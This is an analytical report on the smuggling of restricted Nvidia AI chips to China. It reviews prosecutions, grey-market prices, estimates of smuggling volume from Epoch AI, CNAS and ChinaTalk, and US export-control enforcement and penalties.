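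3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1.
4. Company-1 had a logistics company repack the servers and send them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. This was one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned over those two years, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, press reports have identified Company-1 as a Thai firm and Alibaba as a recipient of servers, which Alibaba denies.

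The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, though many news stories treat all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. Megaspeed was also buying heavily in those weeks, just before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date.

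Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw, a board member, and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

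Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas for auditors to see. Supermicro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspectors, and the defendants allegedly used some of the same dummies again. Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes before the inspection. Sun was also accused of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Relabeled dummies can fool inspectors who only count boxes and read serial numbers. Asking to switch on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the replicas.

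Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break the export controls. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

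Supermicro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Texas, uncovered smugglers who did much of their work inside the United States. Court papers described by The Wire China show that Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, or roughly $23,000 a chip. He bought them through his shell company, Hao Global. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in several Asian countries.

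The first order, in October 2024, was a $10.8 million order for 60 circuit boards that hold up to eight H100s each. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, so the sale needed no export licence, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The next month a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

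The second order was for 300 boards, and this time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025.

Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Investigators say workers there, directed by Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's labels with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand. The exporters sent the goods to Canada, probably on their way to China, and declared them as "adapters", so on paper they looked like a cheap product not subject to export controls.

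Acting on a tip, BIS sent an undercover agent to a warehouse in New Jersey in May 2025 and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered the agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips before the ransom was paid. When the smugglers came back with three lorries, BIS agents seized the goods.

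One smuggling group exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy News, a local outlet in Texas, reported that prosecutors estimated about $50 million worth had reached China.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. No sentence for Hsu or verdict on the other two had been reported by early December 2026.

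Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully, which is a fair question because Hao Global was a shell company ordering chips worth tens of millions of dollars.

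### The Florida case

In November 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in a Florida case against two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors say the front company, Janford Realtor, never took part in a property deal. One of the Americans, Brian Raymond, ran an electronics company in Alabama that allegedly supplied the chips.

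Prosecutors allege that the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Those chips have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 126 H100s. Agents stopped two later shipments. One held ten computers containing H100s, and the other held 50 H200s. No verdict has been reported.

Few American cases have reached sentencing. One did in June 2026, when a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

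### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors have charged people with fraud instead. They argue that a buyer who lies to Dell or Supermicro about who will use a server has deceived the supplier, wherever the server ends up.

Singapore authorities charged three men with fraud in February 2025. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon ran Aperia, a cloud company, and Li Ming controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors put the alleged fraud at about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025). Together these make up the $390 million often quoted for the case. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, as did the final stage of Gatekeeper.

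Prosecutors added charges against Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026 and against four companies in July. They now allege that Aperia's managers deceived Dell, Supermicro and Asus from November 2023 to February 2025 by claiming that Aperia would use the servers itself. Police have also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

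In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, and two companies he helped run. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that these companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million. That is about $109,000 a server, well under half the price of Lui's H100 servers, so many of the 917 probably contained weaker chips or fewer of them. The authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

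Nobody has shown in court that the servers went to China. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that they went to Malaysia and that police are investigating whether they continued elsewhere, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore*. To find out, police need records from other countries. The ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that US authorities had provided little help despite repeated requests. Supermicro replied that it had responded to every request, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*

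All the charges are still unproved. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### The Taiwan cases

Taiwanese prosecutors have gone after people inside the supply chain. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300, a more powerful version of the B200. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, and they were worth about $40 million, or $540,000 each. The servers took three routes:

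| Route to mainland China | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly from Taiwan | 16 |
| Through Japan and then Hong Kong | 8 |

A company in Japan that some of the defendants had set up received eight servers. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and supplied false information to get round the controls.

The checks that should have stopped these sales included Nvidia's own approval and a visit to the customer by company staff, required for any order of more than eight high-end servers. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, so the person in charge of a check was allegedly part of the scheme, as in the Supermicro case. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, and Supermicro said its own cooperation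 had led to the arrests of the two employees. No convictions had been reported by early December.

### Sellers and prices inside China

Reporters have easily found sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips online, and reached 25 of them. The next month, representatives of 11 companies told the New York Times that they sold or transported such chips, and the newspaper found dozens more companies offering them online. One businessman showed its reporters messages about a $103 million server delivery from Hong Kong to mainland China that included more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

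These counts show that sellers felt no need to hide, but they do not measure how many chips were on sale. Several dealers may advertise the same batch, some may have no chips, and one large dealer can sell more than all the others combined.

Using contracts, company filings and interviews, the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in about three months of 2025, after the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. The most popular was the B200. A server with eight of them sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or up to $489,000, about 50% more than in the United States. At the top price, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 B200s. The period overlaps with the weeks in which Company-1's $510 million of servers allegedly went to China, so the two figures may include some of the same machines.

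A mark-up of 50% is large enough to attract smugglers. On a $10 million order, it would leave $5 million for intermediaries, freight and profit. Grunewald told The Wire China that many of the people involved are opportunists, such as legitimate traders who discover that reselling these chips pays much better than their usual business.

Prices also give a rough idea of how scarce the chips are. The mark-up on the B200 in 2025 was modest for a banned product, which suggests that smugglers were meeting much of the demand. Supply had clearly fallen behind demand by October 2026, when a dealer wanted over 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the older and weaker H200s. The price alone doesn't show how much of the change was due to arrests, China's own limits on imports or growing demand for computing power.

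Asking prices can also mislead. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for its two H200s that month, eight would cost about 3.5 million yuan, although a complete server contains other expensive parts.

Nvidia argues that building data centres from smuggled products makes no sense technically or economically, because data centres are huge and complex and the company does not support restricted chips. This argument is strong for the largest clusters but weaker for a buyer who wants a few dozen servers. The prices buyers have paid also suggest that many are willing to do without Nvidia's support.

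### Buyers in public records

Chinese universities and state institutes publish many of their purchasing contracts, and some list restricted chips. C4ADS searched contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 such chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each.

A research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The supplier, like many other sellers, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by a state defence shipbuilder, invited bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract.

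Such purchases are easy to miss because the chips often appear in just a few lines of an order for many products. A hospital linked to Peking University, for instance, ordered an Nvidia network switch together with Dell storage and a Huawei server.

C4ADS also searched Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or about $268,000 per shipment, which is close to the price of one of Lui's H100 servers.

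These numbers are tiny next to those in the court cases. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 was worth 300 times as much as the 56 chips. The difference is mostly due to gaps in the public records. Private companies, which buy most of China's AI chips, do not have to publish their contracts, and armed forces rarely publish sensitive ones. A contract may also say "server" without naming the chip inside. A search of trade data for Nvidia's products finds only honestly described shipments, so it would have missed the boards that Gatekeeper's smugglers declared as adapters.

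The records can also overstate smuggling. A contract that names an A100 does not prove smuggling, since a dealer could have imported the chip legally before August 2022 and resold it years later. The same goes for A800s imported before October 2023. The evidence is better for chips that were never legal to sell to China without a licence, such as the H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented before licensed deliveries began.

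The C4ADS findings are therefore good evidence that a channel exists and of who uses it, but they are almost no use for estimating how many chips pass through it. If the next search found 112 chips instead of 56, smuggling might have doubled, or more universities might have written the model number in their contracts.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smuggling schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading AI developers need. But he thought the smuggled chips could still be going to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

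## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

The US government has not published a total, and court cases and press reports cover only the smuggling that has been detected, so researchers have to estimate the rest. In the most detailed estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI calculated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is three times the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s China imported before April 2025, and about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI was 90% confident that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

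The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated both how many smuggled chips left the legal supply chain and how many reached buyers in China. The two results should roughly agree because they measure the same chips.

Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations. The researcher gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a value from each range at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is. If the researcher chose a range badly, more runs do not correct the error.

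### Adding up the alleged cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. For Alan Hsu's company Hao Global, for example, it counted the 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, not the 7,000 chips Hsu agreed to buy. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

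| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
| Eight smaller cases | About 13,000 | 13,000 | 5% |

Few of these numbers are direct counts. Epoch AI calculated the Supermicro figure by converting $2.5 billion of servers into chips, assuming that half were B200s. The Megaspeed figure is the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported minus the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia's staff catalogued.

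Epoch AI then discounted the list, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In its simulation, it assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also cut the remaining total by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

The last step accounts for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's middle guess is that known cases make up 25% of the total, so it multiplies them by about four.

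A simplified version takes only a few lines. Without any discounts, the total would be:

282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million

Taking the middle of each range for the two big cases leaves 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 55,500 for Megaspeed. With 30,000 for all the others, the sum is about 191,000, and 80% of that is 153,000:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified version comes close to the same range just by changing the detection rate:

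| Share of smuggling detected | Total without discounts | Total with discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 352,500 | 191,000 |

The study gives a range of 10% to 80% for this input in its main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. The choice hardly affects the median, but it does affect how small the total could be.

### Counting the sellers in China

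The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took most of this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024.

In their paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist began with the 70 or so distributors that the Wall Street Journal had found advertising restricted chips. They thought the true number of sellers could be half or double that, because not every advertiser has chips and not every dealer advertises, so they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The low end matches the average in press reports, and the high end allows for dealers who regularly fill large orders.

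If both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, the total for 2024 is under 8,000 chips. If both are at the top, it is 1.8 million. The middle of each range, in the multiplicative sense that suits such wide ranges, is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Some Chinese companies may arrange smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI guessed that dealers handle about 82% of the smuggled chips, which raises the estimated total to roughly 146,000.

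For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200 sellers because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when Chinese companies could not buy the H20. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

Epoch AI also had to assume how closely the sellers' volumes move together. Treating them as independent would make the range for the total too narrow, because high and low volumes would cancel out, while assuming that every seller sold the same amount would make it too wide. Epoch AI let volumes differ between sellers but included a shared factor, such as a good year for the whole market. The resulting resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

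### Combining the two results

In each round of the simulation, Epoch AI averaged a diversion result with a resale result, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined figure was 660,000. The weighting alone would have put it a little below 615,000, the midpoint of the two medians, but both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which raised it.

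Suppose, for example, that each of the two methods gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million with equal probability, so that both medians are 500,000. There are nine possible pairs of results, and the median of their averages is 750,000. It is higher than 500,000 because a high result pulls an average up much further than a low result pulls it down.

Averaging also narrows the range, because the two methods rarely both give extreme results in the same round. This would be reasonable if the methods made unrelated errors that tended to cancel out. But if one of them is wrong, averaging it with the other doesn't help. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two results at random in each round, the median would have fallen between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would have been wider.

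Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. This seems a little too strong, since its combined range starts at 290,000 and its diversion range at 180,000.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Besides smuggling by dealers, it considered a second pathway, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips openly and send some on to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the dealers' pathway mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

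As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. The listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing had matched these averages, the sellers would have had nearly 100,000 chips between them in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

In October 2023 the same authors had forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later estimate for that year, made after journalists began to investigate, was eleven times as high.

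Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, extended the count to 2025. It counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100 and added a simulated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The total is 452,000, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million.

Epoch AI set its own figures beside these:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
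|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is 23% higher than the others' when measured in chips, and 47% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 when measured in H100-equivalents. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about a third were old A100s, while Epoch AI put the share nearer a sixth. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed, and a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as more than two H100s.

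### Why the agreement proves little

All three estimates fall well within one another's ranges, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. If 70 advertisers is a poor guide to the number of real dealers, all three are wrong in the same direction. They also depend on the same few press investigations and, for 2025, on the Supermicro indictment, which raised ChinaTalk's median for that year by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

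The agreement between Epoch AI's own two methods is better evidence, though these also overlap. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced in mid-2025 to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. An unknown number of these may have come from the Supermicro case, since Supermicro's servers were popular with the dealers.

Such an overlap would not inflate the total, because Epoch AI did not add the two sides together. The list of alleged cases could also count some chips twice, because a broker in China may have sold chips whose diversion is listed as a separate case. But cases that describe both diversion and resale make up only 3% of the list.

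### The two cases that matter most

Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for 89% of the alleged computing power, and the estimate moves a long way with either of them. In the simplified calculation, with a detection rate of 25%, the total changes as follows:

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Middle values for both cases | 612,000 |
| All 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips went to China | 790,000 |
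| None of the Megaspeed chips went to China | 434,000 |
| Only $510 million of the Supermicro servers went to China | 366,000 |
| Both of the last two | 188,000 |

The last figure is probably too low, since the Supermicro indictment says "most" of the servers went to China. The evidence of smuggling is weaker in the Megaspeed case, because prosecutors have not charged anyone and the missing chips may be in a warehouse.

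Some smaller entries may also be too high. Epoch AI counted the $250 million in the Aperia case as 10,000 H100s, but the low price at which Aperia sold 917 of its servers suggests that many of them held weaker chips. But the list may also omit some known smuggling. According to Allen, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, and each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per H100, the price in one broker's deal, the eight networks' deals would amount to at least 16,000 chips. The brokers on Epoch AI's list account for fewer than 10,000.

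### The borrowed detection rate

Epoch AI based the 25% detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and used no data on chip smuggling itself. It considered tax evasion and corporate fraud better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also leave financial records, and one arrest can expose years of earlier sales.

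The comparison with tax evasion is reasonable but loose. A tax authority can audit taxpayers at random to see how much evasion its ordinary checks miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of exported AI chips. CNAS proposed software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China, partly because it would provide this kind of data.

Using one detection rate for every case is also doubtful, because a scheme as large as the one at Supermicro is harder to hide than a broker's 200 chips. Suppose investigators had found half of the smuggling by large operations but only a tenth of the rest. The discounted Supermicro and Megaspeed cases would then imply 258,000 H100-equivalents, and the smaller cases 240,000. The total of about 500,000 is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but nearly half would have come through small networks, compared with about a sixth under a single rate. Investigators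 would gain less from watching only the biggest buyers.

### Evidence since April 2026

New charges would add only 3% or 4% to the chip total from alleged smuggling cases. The $300 million in Greg Lui's case would buy about 8,500 H100s at the price in his order, $281,000 per server. The 74 servers in the Taiwan case, with eight B300s each, would add at least 1,300 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may have moved in 2026, after the period the estimate covers.

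Epoch AI's estimate already allows for undetected smuggling, so even a large new case would not necessarily raise the total. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in October makes the Supermicro allegations more credible, but it does not show how many servers reached China.

Jensen Huang's testimony at a Senate hearing on 3 December made the evidence about Megaspeed more confusing. He said publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He gave no number. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed's missing chips may therefore include some that Nvidia wasn't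 allowed to see.

That same week Reuters described internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, nearly three times the $4.6 billion of imports in customs data. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports that the records cover 110 contracts, orders, deposits and loans. The total therefore probably includes some transactions more than once, and many of the chips may never have arrived. The records do not show any hardware going to China. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* explains that some of the largest entries are for computing power that Megaspeed was to supply to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex from data centres abroad. A customer that large gave Megaspeed good reason to keep its chips in Southeast Asia, which slightly weakens the case that the missing ones went to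 China.

The most useful new evidence comes from trade statistics, which do not depend on journalists or prosecutors. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, since a smuggler has to mislead officials in Malaysia but can declare the servers honestly in China, where the trade is legal.

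The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 H100s at Lui's price, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of dollars to computing power that Epoch AI used for the Supermicro case. Either figure would be a large flow through one country and consistent with a total of several hundred thousand. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters declare where they are sending them, so a Malaysian server sold through Singapore can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

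Since 30 April, Epoch AI has included its smuggling estimate in its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Anyone who uses those data to measure China's computing power is therefore relying partly on the guess about the detection rate.

None of the three estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thought the break-up of several large smuggling operations might have reduced the flow of chips. The rise in grey-market prices by October fits that explanation but does not prove it.

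## How the controls are enforced

The seller is usually the first to check a sale of AI chips and, if the sale needs no licence, often the only one to check it before the chips leave. BIS agents generally get involved after delivery, and prosecutors later than that.

### What sellers have to check

The export regulations forbid sellers to ignore warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, but do not require them to investigate every customer in depth. A seller that sees a red flag must get a convincing explanation before shipping. If it ships without one, BIS can treat it as having known where the goods were going.

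BIS's general list of red flags is decades old and covers all kinds of goods. It includes a customer who:

- will not say how it will use the product;
- orders something that does not fit its line of business;
- offers cash for an expensive item;
- turns down routine installation or maintenance;
- gives a freight company as the final destination.

In May 2025 BIS added guidance on AI chips. It advised sellers to be wary of customers with no record of buying such chips before October 2022, and of data centres that cannot show they have the power and cooling to run what they order. Many honest cloud companies also have no purchase record from before that date, because hundreds of them started up during the AI boom.

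Sellers' checks stop some orders. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three men of trying to buy Nvidia servers for China through sham customers in Thailand. According to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), the men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and the group's later attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. But the first refusal didn't prevent the group from trying again, and smugglers need only one seller to accept their order.

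### The makers' own inspections

Nvidia reaches most users through server makers and distributors, and Jensen Huang told the Senate that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," The Korea Times reported. Nvidia visits some of these users after delivery, and Supermicro audits some of its customers.

A company's inspectors have no right to enter a building if the owner refuses. The company can only stop selling to the customer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. It also loses revenue when it concludes that a large customer is a fraud, so its inspectors are checking sales their employer would prefer to keep. In the Supermicro case, compliance staff became suspicious, and prosecutors say a board member worked to overrule them.

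### BIS's budget and staff

BIS checks foreign sites itself, through export control officers at US embassies and consulates. It made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped. The officers abroad made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks per officer in a year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to laboratory chemicals.

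The number of officers has since doubled. According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, BIS asked for $303 million for 2026, received $235 million, and has asked for $450 million for 2027. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement figures in the table come from his testimony.

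| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not provide all of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give BIS $414.2 million, still 76% more than in 2026, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. By comparison, the number of funded positions at BIS grew only from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, according to GAO, which also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

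These sums are small compared with the trade BIS has to watch. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $120 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the 2026 enforcement budget equals a little over two hours of those sales. The servers that Company-1 bought from Supermicro cost twenty times that budget. Many of Nvidia's chips never leave the United States, which narrows the task, but BIS's agents also police exports to Russia, Iran and everywhere else.

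### Penalties

BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024.

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million for exports to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Cadence admitted in a plea agreement that its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. The US government believes the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions.

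In February 2026 Applied Materials, a manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, Gerut reported. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows in such a case.

A few large cases account for most of the increase. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 financial year, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, and Applied Materials accounted for about 98% of that. Both settlements concerned tools for designing and making chips. They should make large American suppliers more careful, but they are weak evidence of the risks facing a broker with a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

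David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, thinks the fines are too low even for companies. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Fines under the law on military exports can be up to $1.2 million per violation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Peters has also asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, because investigations often take years.

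Peters' unit cost $87 million in the 2025 financial year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Officials often point out that enforcement pays for itself, which is a good argument for hiring more agents. But the revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because it would fall to zero if the fines led everyone to obey the law.

### Profit and punishment

Take one of the H100 servers in Greg Lui's case, at $281,000. With the 50% mark-up that the Financial Times found on smuggled B200 servers in 2025, it would bring in $140,500 for the smugglers to share after they had recovered the purchase price. The maximum civil fine would be twice the price, or $562,000. Ignoring other costs, smuggling pays on average unless the chance of being fined is above 25%:

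$140,500 ÷ $562,000 = 25%

Epoch AI's central estimate is that known cases account for 25% of smuggled chips. But the chance of paying a fine must be much lower, because many known cases have led to no penalty, and a shell company may have no money left when BIS finds it. Fines alone are therefore probably too weak to deter most smugglers.

Prison is a more serious threat. Deliberately breaking the export controls carries up to 20 years, and the Supermicro defendants face that maximum. But the Chinese national sentenced in California in June 2026 got a year and a day. One of the three men accused over the Thai orders allegedly wrote that each order could bring millions in profit. Someone who expected that much profit and at most about a year in prison might well take the risk.

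BIS's investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in the 2025 financial year, or about three and a half years per conviction. That average makes sentences in chip cases look harsher than they are, because it includes gunrunners and a defendant who got 16 years in a case that involved cocaine trafficking and aircraft exports.

Whether smugglers are punished also depends on where they are. American agents can arrest a businessman in Los Angeles or Houston, but not the buyers in Shenzhen or many of the middlemen. A smuggling network can replace an American supplier more easily than the courts can bring a foreign organiser to trial.

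### Where American law stops

BIS claims authority over a restricted chip wherever it goes, but its officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site. In China, where reselling the chips is legal, no local authority has a reason to seize them. The United States therefore depends on the countries the chips pass through, each of which enforces its own law.

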